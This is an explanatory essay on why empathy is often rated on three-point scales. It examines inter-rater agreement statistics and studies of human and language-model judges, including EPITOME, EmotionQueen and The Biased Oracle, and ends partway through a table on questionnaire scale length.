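# Why empathy is often rated on three-point scales, and how well raters can tell the levels apart

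## How empathy is rated and how agreement between raters is measured

An empathy rating is a score for how much empathy a reply expresses. Psychotherapy researchers have used such scores since the 1960s, mainly to study counsellors' training and the outcomes of therapy, and computer scientists now use them to evaluate chatbots. The rater reads or hears the reply and picks one of a few ordered levels. Some schemes have three levels, and others have five, seven or nine. Designers who choose three usually argue that raters cannot reliably tell a 3 from a 4 on a longer scale. Whether they are right depends partly on how reliability is defined, and statisticians define it in several ways.

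*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents a scheme called EPITOME, which includes a three-point scale for "interpretations", meaning how far a reply communicates an understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences. A reply that communicates none gets 0. A bare mention of understanding, such as "I understand how you feel", gets 1. In the paper's example of the top level, somebody on a support forum writes, "I am about to have an anxiety attack", and a stranger answers, "This must be terrifying." The answer gets 2 because it names the feeling.

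For a five-point scale, take the one that Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, wrote for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. In shortened form, their levels of empathy are these:

| Level | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no attention to the client's perspective |
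| 2 | Occasional attempts to explore it, perhaps with a mistaken understanding |
| 3 | Active attempts to understand, with modest success |
| 4 | Repeated attempts and accurate understanding, mostly of what the client has said outright |
| 5 | Deep understanding that extends to what the client means but has left unsaid |

Coders normally apply these levels to twenty minutes of a session, so using them on a single sentence is only an illustration, but it shows how raters can disagree. One rater could give the reply a 5 because it names terror, a feeling the person on the forum never mentioned. Another could give it a 4, arguing that an anxiety attack is itself fear, so the reply only restates what the person said explicitly. A third might give it no more than a 3 because it is just one stock phrase. All three would probably have given it a 2 on EPITOME's scale.

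### Whose empathy, and which kind

Sharma and colleagues rate expressed empathy, the empathy an observer finds in the words of a reply, and note that the recipient may feel something different. They did not ask recipients, because that is difficult and carries ethical risks when people are in distress. They also cite psychotherapy research in which expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes.

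Observers and recipients can score the same reply very differently. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how communication experts, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and the recipients themselves scored supportive replies. On six of the nine questions, the crowdworkers came closer to the recipients than the experts did. Median agreement with the recipients was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness explains some of this, since crowdworkers and recipients may both score generously. Even so, 0.11 is too low to treat an expert's score as a measure of how a reply made someone feel.

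An older dissertation by Kurtz compared six measures of counsellors' empathy and found them unrelated to one another. Clients' own perceptions best predicted how counselling turned out, though Kurtz drew this conclusion tentatively and studied only college students.

Empathy can also mean a personal trait. Steibe, Butler and Lee describe a distinction between empathy as a natural disposition and as something a person can learn through training. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) finds that language researchers variously treat empathy as a trait, a passing state or a function that words serve in a conversation. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the trait aside because attributing it to a language model raises a puzzle about what "empathy" means. An observer can score a chatbot's reply without deciding whether the chatbot has feelings.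 From here on, "empathy rating" means an observer's rating of expressed empathy.

The two remaining kinds are affective empathy, which is sharing or responding warmly to another person's feelings, and cognitive empathy, which is understanding those feelings and the person's point of view. EPITOME rates them on separate scales. "I feel really sad for you" gets the top level for emotional reactions, the affective part. Interpretations and explorations belong to the cognitive part. Explorations are questions about what the person has not yet said, such as "Are you feeling alone right now?" Moyers and colleagues rate only cognitive empathy, and tell coders not to count warmth, sympathy or support toward the empathy score. A rater following both sets of instructions could therefore, without being inconsistent, give "I feel really sad for you" the top score on EPITOME's emotional reactions scale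 and close to the minimum on Moyers and colleagues' scale.

A rubric is the set of written instructions that states what the rater is scoring and what each level means. The description of a single level is called a level definition. Rubrics differ a great deal in how much they define. Moyers and colleagues give a sentence and several examples for each of their five levels. The five-point scale that Kumar and colleagues introduced has short labels such as "slightly" and "somewhat", so raters must largely decide for themselves what each level means.

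A rater can be a person or an automated judge, which is a language model that scores text by a rubric. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each model a fixed template with the rubric and the range of permitted scores, and tell it to return a single number.

### Levels and boundaries

The levels have an order, but nobody knows how far apart they are. In EPITOME, a response needs a hint of understanding to score 1 and a specific feeling or experience to score 2. There is no reason to think these two steps add equal amounts of empathy. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, point out that the numbers on such a scale are only labels and any distance between them is arbitrary. Researchers commonly assume equal spacing anyway, because averages and most of the statistics below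 require it.

A scale with *k* levels has *k* − 1 boundaries between neighbouring levels, so three levels have two boundaries, five have four, and nine have eight. At each boundary, two raters can give different scores even when they see nearly the same thing in the reply. Kumar and colleagues give an example from EPITOME's scale for explorations, the reply "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" Every expert scored it as weak because it was superficial and pushed the effort back onto the person asking for help, but a crowdworker scored it as strong. They all saw an exploration in the reply but disagreed about which side of the upper boundary it fell on.

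A boundary between two levels causes disagreement only if some replies fall near it and raters place it differently, so doubling the number of boundaries doesn't necessarily double the disagreement. If every reply in a batch is either cold or deeply understanding, raters will rarely disagree about the middle of a five-point scale.

### Agreement and reliability

Two raters agree on an item when they give it the same level, and exact agreement is the share of items on which they agree. Reliability, by contrast, is the extent to which differences in scores reflect differences between the items rather than between raters or occasions.

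Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, use a made-up example to show how reliability differs from agreement. Three judges rate ten counsellors on a nine-point empathy scale. The first judge's scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The second judge scores every counsellor two points higher than the first does, and the third scores them four points higher. The judges rank the counsellors identically, but exact agreement is zero because no two judges give the same counsellor the same score.

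Every judge puts the same four counsellors at the top, so these ratings work well for picking the four most empathic. They can't be used to decide who has reached level 5, because the first judge passes two counsellors, the second passes six and the third passes all ten. The complaint that raters "can't tell a 3 from a 4" confuses ranking with assigning levels. Raters may see clearly that two replies differ in empathy and still disagree about which scores to give them.

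Tinsley and Weiss also construct the opposite case. Three judges give all ten counsellors scores between 3 and 5, and for seven of the ten, the judges' scores lie within one point of each other. Agreement looks fairly good, but reliability is about zero because the counsellors' scores barely differ and the small differences are mostly noise. The counsellors may really have been alike, or the judges may have used the scale badly. To find out which, Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same judges rate a group of counsellors who are known to differ.

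### The formulas

Exact agreement has an obvious weakness, which is that raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is exact agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. C is the sum, over all levels, of the share of items that the first rater puts in a level multiplied by the share that the second rater puts there. Kappa is above zero only when raters match exactly more often than chance would produce, and near misses count as disagreements. For the first two judges in the example, A is 0. The only levels that both judges use are 3, 4 and 5, and each judge gives each of these levels to a fifth of the counsellors, so C is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. Kappa is therefore −0.14, slightly worse than chance, even though the two judges rank everyone in the same order.

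Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, set out the linear and the quadratic versions. The quadratic one, which Kumar and colleagues use, amounts to this:

κ_w = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² pᵢⱼ] / [Σ (i − j)² pᵢ qⱼ]

The top sum is the average squared distance between the two raters' levels, where pᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater puts in level *i* and the second in level *j*. The bottom sum is the average squared distance expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. Weighted kappa is higher when raters stay close to each other, and especially when they avoid large disagreements, because a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The first two judges are always two levels apart, so the top sum is 4. The bottom sum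 is 8, and weighted kappa is 0.50.

The choice of formula affects measured agreement on short scales too. Vanbelle and colleagues work through a case in which two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during birth as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed exactly on 23 recordings (70 per cent) and were one level apart on the other ten. Plain kappa was 0.55 and quadratically weighted kappa was 0.77. Reporting only the weighted kappa would be accurate, but it would give readers a different impression from the other two figures. Vanbelle and colleagues also advise against the popular tables that translate a kappa into a word such as "fair" or "substantial", because the value depends on the weights and on the mix of items.

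The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items. Tinsley and Weiss give it as:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (r − 1) W)

B, the mean square between items in an analysis of variance, grows as the items' average scores spread out. W is the error, the variation in scores that the items do not explain, and *r* is the number of raters. The ICC is high only when the differences between items are much larger than the error.

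The ICC then depends on what counts as error. In the example with three judges, B is 6.67. If differences in the judges' general generosity or strictness do not count as error, W is 0 and the ICC is 1.00. If they do count, W is 4 and the ICC drops to .18. Tinsley and Weiss recommend leaving these differences out when the same judges rate everybody and the decision is based on their average or on ranks. They recommend counting them when different judges rate different people, or when the result should hold for new judges.

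Li, Zhao and colleagues use a third version, which suits a fixed panel of raters and estimates the differences in their strictness separately:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (r − 1) W + (r/n)(R − W))

In this version, W leaves out the raters' general strictness, *n* is the number of items, and R measures how far apart the raters' averages lie. To score well, raters have to give the same numbers, not just the same order. The three judges would get .36. The same set of ratings can therefore yield an ICC of 1.00, .36 or .18, depending on the version, and readers learn very little from an ICC if the version isn't named.

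Quadratically weighted kappa, the ICC and Krippendorff's alpha are closely related. With more than about 20 items, quadratically weighted kappa is practically equal to an ICC that counts differences in raters' strictness as error. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and researchers like it because it works with any number of raters, with missing scores and with different kinds of scale. Kumar and colleagues computed both alpha and weighted kappa for their experts, and the medians were close, at 0.55 for alpha and 0.58 for weighted kappa.

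### When scores bunch together

Raters can agree closely on a scale that is of little use. If every rater gives every item a 2, exact agreement is perfect but the scores carry no information. Such a scale lacks discriminative power, the ability to separate items that differ. Extra levels can add discriminative power, but only if raters use them and use them consistently.

Scores can bunch in the middle of a scale because many raters avoid the ends. They can also bunch at the top. This is called a ceiling effect, and it hides differences between items because most of them receive the highest level. For example, a five-point scale might work well on therapists from an ordinary clinic, but in a highly trained group nearly every score might be a 4 or a 5. The ICC would then be lower even if the raters were just as careful, because the differences between therapists would be smaller and the error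 would not.

Raters can therefore leave some of the levels on a form almost unused. Sharma and colleagues' raters scored 7,062 replies from TalkLife, an online peer-support network. For emotional reactions, they gave 2,945 replies the middle level, "weak". For interpretations, they rated 5,533 replies "none", 178 "weak" and 1,351 "strong", so the three-point scale worked almost as a two-point one.

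## The argument for two or three levels

Empathy has no known correct value, so one person's rating can only be checked against another's. Kumar and colleagues note that empathic communication has no universally agreed framework, and they compare raters with each other instead of assuming that each reply has a correct score. Researchers also haven't settled on a common way to rate empathy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of studies comparing their empathy, found that all but one of the studies used a custom or unvalidated measure. Eight of them asked a single question with answers from 1 to 5, ranging from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic" or similar labels.

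Defenders of short scales conclude that the boundaries in the middle of a scale are a matter of taste. Most people can recognise a reply with no empathy in it, and most can recognise an outstanding one. But nothing in the replies determines where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, so different raters draw the line in different places. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), part of a guide for engineers who test language models, makes this complaint about rating scales in general. It adds that people often choose a middle value to avoid a hard decision. This habit is called central tendency, and it means that many 3s may come from raters who were unsure.

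Ratings of single words show the same pattern. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023), which examines how people rate words from abstract to concrete, starts from the well-known observation that raters agree strongly about extreme words and less about those in between. Some of this is arithmetic. On a five-point scale, a word can average close to 5 only if nearly everyone gives it a 5, but it can average 3 if everyone chooses 3 or if half choose 1 and half choose 5. The study also concludes that the disputed words really are intermediate, which complicates the argument for removing middle levels, because the same could be true of lukewarm replies.

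If middle boundaries cause disagreement, a scale with fewer of them should produce fewer disagreements. Suppose replies lie evenly along a line from 0 to 100, and two raters always place the same reply 10 points apart. They give different scores whenever a boundary falls between their placements. With evenly spaced boundaries, this happens for roughly 10 per cent of replies on a two-level scale, 20 per cent on a three-level scale and 40 per cent on a five-level scale. But each disagreement is larger on a scale with fewer levels, because a one-level difference covers a quarter of the five-level scale, half of the three-level scale and all of the two-level scale. Averaged over all replies, the disagreement is about 10 per cent of the range on all three scales.

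Removing boundaries between levels therefore achieves less than the count of disagreements suggests. The more promising part of the argument is that a designer with only two or three levels may be able to define each one so clearly that raters recognise it on sight. This would bring their perceptions closer together.

### Levels that depend on what the reply contains

EPITOME, the scheme by Sharma and colleagues, is a good example of such definitions. It adapts older scales, which therapists had designed for long face-to-face conversations, to short written replies on support forums. Raters give each reply separate scores of 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. The examples below all answer the forum post about an anxiety attack.

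| | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Hints at warmth or concern without naming the feeling: "Everything will be fine" | Names the feeling: "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Merely mentions understanding: "I understand how you feel" | Names the other person's feeling or experience, or describes a similar one: "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks a generic question: "What happened?" | Asks about a particular feeling or experience: "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

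A reply that only gives advice, only states facts or insults the person gets 0 on all three.

In every row, a reply moves from 1 to 2 by becoming specific. The rater only has to look for a named feeling, a described experience or a specific question, rather than weigh how much empathy the reply expresses. Raters can agree on this much more easily than on whether a reply is "fairly empathic" or "quite empathic". The disadvantage is that "I feel really sad for you" gets the top level even if the writer pastes it under every post.

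Sharma and colleagues thought empathy was too nuanced for ordinary short-term crowdwork, so they hired eight people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and trained them. The trainees worked through ten examples with written feedback on right and wrong answers, discussed the instructions in a phone call of up to an hour, and then rated 20 exchanges each, which the researchers checked by hand. Two went no further, while the others received more feedback and at least two later spot checks. For every score, raters also highlighted the words in the reply that justified it.

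Cohen's kappa, averaged over all pairs of raters, was 0.69 for emotional reactions, 0.61 for interpretations and 0.76 for explorations, which is respectable for ratings of empathy. Experts who later used the same scale for Kumar and colleagues agreed well on explorations but poorly on interpretations. It is impossible to say how much of the agreement among Sharma and colleagues' raters came from having three levels, because those raters also had careful definitions and far more training than most crowdworkers get. Sharma and colleagues describe the three levels but don't argue that raters couldn't have told more levels apart.

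The label counts allow a rough test of whether middle levels cause disagreement. Very few replies were rated "weak" on the interpretations scale on either TalkLife or Reddit, where the count was 115 of 3,081 (3.7 per cent). The crowdworkers' form probably explains this. For emotional reactions and explorations, it offered three answers corresponding to none, weak and strong. For interpretations, it offered only "no" and "yes", and raters who chose "yes" then ticked one or more descriptions, such as a guess about the person's feelings, a paraphrase or a mention of similar experiences. Sharma and colleagues presumably worked out "weak" and "strong" from the ticks.

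If the middle level were the main source of disagreement, raters should have agreed more on interpretations than on emotional reactions. The table combines data from both websites. Its last column estimates exact agreement from kappa, assuming each rater used the levels in the same proportions as the whole collection.

| | Replies at the middle level | Kappa | Implied exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
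| Emotional reactions | 38% | 0.69 | 83% |
| Interpretations | 3% | 0.61 | 83% |
| Explorations | 9% | 0.76 | 91% |

Raters agreed equally often on emotional reactions and on interpretations, although the middle level was common on the first scale and rare on the second. Kappa is lower for interpretations because raters who mostly choose "none" agree more often by chance. Three scales are too few to prove much, and they measure different things. Still, the pattern suggests that the middle level did little to reduce agreement when it was clearly defined, and that raters can often disagree about whether a reply shows any understanding at all.

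### Getting rid of the middle

Some designers go further and score each reply as a success or a failure. *EmotionQueen* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing language models. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 statements about events such as promotions, illnesses and accidents. The models under test replied to the statements, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Each reply could earn one point, called PASS, for recognising the important event, emotion or intention, and another, called WIN, for responding to it with empathy.

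In one of their examples, a user says they visited their sick mother in hospital and then went to the supermarket. A model that identifies the hospital visit as the key event gets the PASS point. The reply "Is your mother okay?" also gets the WIN point. "Everyone's mother gets sick eventually" does not get the WIN point, and neither does a reply that calls the illness "troublesome" and hopes the mother "doesn't keep you too busy".

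Chen and colleagues say they disregard "ambiguous middle results" because the difference between intermediate levels, such as 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, is hard to measure objectively. They give this reason in one sentence and offer no experiment to support it, such as having raters score the same replies on a two-level and a five-level scale to see which produces better agreement.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of three volunteers, all psychology graduate students, and found a correlation of 0.991. But they replaced any statement on which the volunteers' own agreement fell below 0.7, so the comparison left out many of the ambiguous cases that had worried them. The correlation is therefore weaker support for 0-or-1 scoring than it seems.

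The instructions to GPT-4 in the appendix, however, use three levels. For statements with a hidden emotion, for example, GPT-4 is told to give 2 for an appropriate response, such as sympathy or an offer of help. It gives 1 for a reply that recognises the emotion but handles it badly, perhaps by being impolite or simply asking "how do you feel", and 0 for a complete failure. PASS and WIN appear to be two cutoffs on this scale, with PASS meaning 1 or more and WIN meaning 2. The published results fit this reading, since no model has a higher WIN rate than PASS rate on any of the four tasks. The PyPI documentation for *judges*, a software library that includes automated judges based on the benchmark, also lists all four tasks as using "a 3-point scale".

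If this reading is right, Chen and colleagues kept a middle level and reported it in two parts. Their middle level is also fairly good, because "noticed the feeling but responded badly" describes a recognisable kind of reply, which most 3s do not.

### Three levels for automated judges

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, cite the sentence about 3 and 4 as their reason for using a scale from 1 to 3. They describe three levels with explicit definitions as "balancing reliability with discriminative power", and expect finer distinctions to be especially hard for human raters. Their results can be used to check both the reliability and the discriminative power of the scale.

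They had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, write short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis. The 156 scenarios varied the patient's age, gender, education, region of origin and disease, so there were 312 speeches in all. The same two models then served as automated judges and rated every speech twice, once for affective and once for cognitive empathy. The core of the level definitions reads as follows:

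| Level | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Shows little or no emotional resonance with the speaker" | "Overlooks or misrepresents the speaker's perspective" |
| 2 | "Acknowledges the speaker's feelings but only partially shares or validates them" | "Engages with the speaker's experience but lacks nuance" |
| 3 | "Genuinely shares in and validates the speaker's emotional state" | "Clearly reflects the speaker's situation with insight and precision" |

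These definitions are less concrete than EPITOME's. Two raters could agree on what a speech says and still disagree about whether it lacks nuance, or whether it shares the patient's feelings "partially" or "genuinely". A designer can define three levels so that raters recognise each one on sight, but using only three levels doesn't guarantee this.

The scale did little to distinguish levels of cognitive empathy. Average scores were about 2.8 to 3.0 in every group of patients, whatever their age, diagnosis, education, region or gender. GPT-4o never gave a 1, and its overall average was 2.85, so it gave about 265 of the 312 speeches a 3 and the rest a 2. Claude's average was 2.81, so it gave at least four-fifths of them a 3. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models' cognitive empathy is consistently high, which may well be true, but a ceiling effect would produce the same scores.

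The three-level scale worked better for affective empathy. Speeches about chronic heart disease averaged between 1.6 and 2.3, depending on which model wrote them and which judged them, while speeches about Alzheimer's disease averaged between 2.2 and 3.0. Patients with a medical degree generally received less warmth than patients with a high-school education. Three levels were enough to reveal these differences because the speeches fell on both sides of the boundaries between levels.

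Reliability was poor. The correlations between the two judges' scores were all below 0.5:

| | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Claude 3.7 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Speeches by GPT-4o | 0.28 | −0.01 |

The correlation of −0.01 partly reflects the crowding at the top, since scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly. It also shows that exact agreement can be misleading on a short scale. GPT-4o gave a 3 for cognitive empathy to about 87 per cent of its own speeches, and Claude gave a 3 to about 76 per cent of the same speeches, assuming it used only 2s and 3s. Two judges scoring at those rates would give the same score to roughly seven speeches in ten even if their scores were uncorrelated.

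Both judges gave GPT-4o's speeches a higher average score for affective empathy than Claude's. GPT-4o gave its own speeches 2.68 and Claude's 2.35, while Claude gave GPT-4o's speeches 2.34 and its own 2.08. Yao and colleagues interpret this as two opposite biases, with GPT-4o inflating its own scores and Claude deflating its own. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's speeches were warmer, since both judges preferred them by similar margins, and that GPT-4o was the more generous judge. If so, this supports the three-point scale, because judges who agree poorly about individual speeches can still agree about which model scores higher when the scores are averaged over 156 speeches.

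The comparison with human raters was small. Four members of the research team rated speeches that GPT-4o had written for patients with no more than a high-school education. All four rated ten speeches to African women and ten to European women, and two of them each rated another ten to men, for a total of 100 pairs of ratings. GPT-4o's scores were significantly higher than the human averages in all four groups of patients, for both kinds of empathy. Claude's scores did not differ significantly from the human averages, but ten speeches per group is too few to show that Claude and the humans agreed.

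Yao and colleagues report the four raters' averages but no kappa. Two of the raters scored only the twenty speeches to women, so their averages are directly comparable. One averaged 2.35 for affective empathy and 2.65 for cognitive empathy, while the other averaged 2.75 and 2.25. They disagreed about whether the speeches showed more warmth or more understanding, even though they were on the same research team and had explicit definitions of the three levels.

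The gap between the models' scores and the human average was also larger for speeches on which the humans disagreed. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that language models struggle with cases that divide people. The short scale may explain part of the pattern. If a model nearly always gives a 3, any disagreement among the humans pulls their average below 3 and away from the model's usual score.

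Short scales can also cause confusion about how the levels are numbered. Yao and colleagues also scored the speeches with the four tests from Chen and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge. The averages were about 1.1 on the tests for recognising implicit emotions and key events, and about 2.0 on the other two. Yao and colleagues read 1.1 as a score out of 3 and report "severe deficits", but the original instructions number the levels from 0 to 2. If the software kept that numbering, 1.1 is slightly above the middle and 2.0 is a perfect score. That would make more sense, because a speech that announces a diagnosis almost certainly recognises the diagnosis as the key event.

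### Where the ambiguous replies go

The claim that raters can't tell a 3 from a 4 has little support in this line of work. Yao and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who assert it without showing it. The same claim appears in advice on hamel.dev, which is drawn from practice. It may be true, but a designer who cites any of these sources is relying on opinion.

The reasoning also supports two levels rather than three. Chen and colleagues object to ambiguous middle results, and a three-point scale still has a middle level with a boundary on each side. The most natural way to shorten a five-point scale is to merge 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. This removes the boundaries between 1 and 2 and between 4 and 5, but keeps the one people complain about, between 3 and 4. A designer could remove that boundary by merging 2, 3 and 4 instead, but then most ordinary replies would get the same score.

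A two-point scale removes the middle level, but raters still have to score lukewarm replies. Take the reply that calls the mother's illness "troublesome". Chen and colleagues fail it, presumably because it treats her as a burden. Another rater could pass it because it acknowledges that the situation is hard. Both might have chosen the middle level on a three-point scale, but with only two levels they give opposite scores. According to hamel.dev, the forced choice is an advantage because it stops people from hiding their uncertainty in a middle value. This seems right when raters have an opinion but are reluctant to commit to it. When they are truly undecided, their choice is close to random, and the recorded score doesn't show their doubt.

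Defenders of three levels can reasonably reply that a defined middle level is easier to apply than several undefined ones. In EPITOME, weak exploration means asking a generic question, which a rater can recognise. A rater given only the label "somewhat empathic" has nothing comparable to look for. *EduVidQA* (2025), a study of answers to students' questions about lecture videos, offers some support from outside empathy. When two students rated the answers using subjective level definitions, their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.39. The paper reports that more objective definitions fixed the problem.

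Short rubrics also suit crowdworkers, who do much of the rating. Kumar and colleagues point out that detailed guidelines don't make crowdworkers more reliable on small tasks, because the workers tend not to read them. They are more likely to read three one-line definitions than five paragraphs.

Several short ratings can be combined into a finer final score. hamel.dev suggests replacing one long scale with several yes-or-no checks and counting how many the answer passes. Sharma and colleagues similarly add their three scores, giving a total from 0 to 6. They trained a language model to apply the scheme to 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, and the average total was 1.09. When three computer science students rewrote unempathic replies with feedback based on the scheme, the replies' average total rose from 0.8 to 3.0, a larger increase than is possible on a single three-point scale.

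These arguments support clear definitions and narrow questions more than the use of three levels. *EduVidQA* attributes the improvement to the wording of its levels. Moyers and colleagues wrote definitions with examples for all five levels of their empathy scale, so a designer who wants defined levels isn't limited to three. Three good definitions are easier to write than five. To show that raters also apply them more reliably, a study would have to give the same replies to raters using three defined levels and to raters using five, and none of the three studies did that.

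## The argument for five levels or more

People who prefer longer scales usually accept that raters make mistakes at fine boundaries, but they object that removing a boundary also discards the correct distinctions raters made there. Suppose one reply deserves a 4 and another deserves a 5, and raters put them in the right order seven times out of ten. Merging 4 and 5 makes the two replies always tie, which removes the seven correct orderings along with the three mistakes.

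A researcher with five-level scores can merge levels later if the extra detail turns out to be useless, but nobody can recover five levels from three-level scores. In *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough*, Sauro reviews twelve studies that compared three-point scales with longer ones, mostly in surveys. All but one recommended more than three levels, and Sauro calls the superiority of three-point scales a myth.

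### How much information a short scale loses

The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution and a rater sorts them into levels without error. The scores still won't correlate perfectly with quality, because replies of different quality share a level.

With two levels and a cut at the average, the correlation is √(2/π), or about 0.80. With three levels and cuts at an equal distance *c* above and below the average, it is:

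r = 2φ(c) / √(2(1 − Φ(c)))

Here *c* is measured in standard deviations, φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the upper cut, and Φ(c) is the share of replies below that cut. The correlation peaks at 0.90 when *c* is about 0.61, which puts 27 per cent of the replies in the bottom level, 46 per cent in the middle and 27 per cent in the top.

Real raters make errors, so suppose that two raters form an impression of each reply before choosing a level, and that their impressions correlate at 0.60. If the raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, each rater's impressions correlate with true quality at √0.60, or 0.77. If both raters then split the replies into two levels at the average, which is also the median here, their scores correlate at (2/π) arcsin(0.60), or 0.41. The table extends both calculations to longer scales with well-placed cuts.

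| Levels | Score and true quality, perfect rater | Score and true quality, real rater | Scores of two real raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Rater error reduces the correlation with true quality by the same proportion on every scale, so longer scales still have higher correlations. Their defenders therefore think that noise at a fine boundary does less harm than removing the boundary. But the gains shrink quickly. Going from two levels to three adds 0.08 to a real rater's correlation with true quality, while going from three to five adds about 0.05 and from five to seven only about 0.01.

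The calculation assumes that raters' impressions are as accurate on a five-level scale as on a three-level one. If the longer scale confused raters enough to lower the correlation between their impressions from 0.60 to 0.53, five levels would be no better than three. That is not a large drop, and a badly written rubric could plausibly cause it.

A scale also loses information when most replies fall in one level. On EPITOME's interpretations scale, Sharma and colleagues' raters gave 78 per cent of the TalkLife replies the bottom level, 3 per cent the middle and 19 per cent the top. If understanding in those replies followed a bell curve, even perfect scores in these proportions would correlate with it at only 0.72, lower than perfect scores on a two-level scale with a well-placed cut-off. That assumption is doubtful, since many replies may show no understanding at all. If quality were instead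 spread evenly from worst to best, three equal levels would reach 0.94 and five would reach 0.98, so extra levels would add less.

Lost information makes real effects harder to detect. Cohen (1983) warns that splitting a continuous measure in two can shrink the *t* statistic, which researchers use to test whether an effect is more than chance, to between three-fifths and three-quarters of its proper size. Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, give a method for correcting correlations that coarse scales have weakened, and show in simulations that it is accurate. The correction helps researchers estimate how strongly empathy relates to something else, but they can't use it to find out which of two replies with the same score was better.

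### Experiments with questionnaires

Matell and Jacoby (1971) found little sign of these losses. According to Sauro, 360 psychology students answered a 60-item questionnaire about values twice, three weeks apart. The questionnaire had 18 versions, with between 2 and 19 levels. The number of levels made little difference to reliability or validity, which is how well scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Matell and Jacoby concluded that as few as two levels might be enough.

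Only twenty students answered each version. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value between about 0.55 and 0.92, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between two versions. The questionnaire's length also matters, because rounding errors on single items mostly cancel out across 60 items.

Lehmann and Hulbert made a similar point in their 1972 reply, which used simulated answers on scales with three, five, seven and nine levels. They accepted two or three levels for averages over many people and items, but recommended at least five or six when a single scale matters on its own. Even with 30 items added together, six or seven levels instead of three cut the error roughly in half. The calculation above gives nearly the same ratio. With three levels, the standard deviation of a perfect rater's rounding error is 0.44 times that of quality,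 and with seven levels it is 0.21 times.

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on eleven scales with different numbers of levels. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table shows some of the results. "Separation" is a *t* statistic comparing the respondents who gave the highest overall ratings with those who gave the lowest, so a higher number means that the scale distinguished the two groups better.

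| Levels | Correlation between first and second ratings | Separation | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 79 |

The three-point scale did worst on the first two measures, slightly worse even than the two-point scale. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten levels and think the popularity of five-point scales is less justified. Respondents rated the five-point scale easiest to use, though they thought scales with two to four levels were quicker.

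These results are weaker evidence for five levels over three. Those two scales did not differ significantly in repeatability or separation. Ratings on the five-level scale did correlate significantly more strongly with the same person's combined ratings on all the scales (0.95 against 0.90). But most of the eleven scales had five levels or more, so the combined rating favoured longer scales. Respondents also answered the same questions eleven times in one sitting and may have remembered their answers.

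In *Does the number of response options matter* (2019), Simms, Zelazny and colleagues randomly assigned 1,358 students to different versions of a personality questionnaire. Scales with two to five levels were less precise than scales with six or more, but the scores' relationship to outside criteria did not follow the same pattern. In University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), an article about the study, Simms says that "having a precise scale does not mean people can make precise estimates" and gives the example of a nine-point scale on which people have to distinguish "strongly agree" from "very strongly agree".

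The gap between precision and validity is wider in a larger experiment. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, Kutscher and Eid (2024) randomly assigned about 7,000 American online workers to a scale with four, six or eleven levels. The workers used it to rate eight statements about their own well-being, such as "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life." Kutscher and Eid then used a statistical model to separate well-being from habits such as always picking the ends of the scale.

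| | 4 levels | 6 levels | 11 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability after adjusting for habits | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
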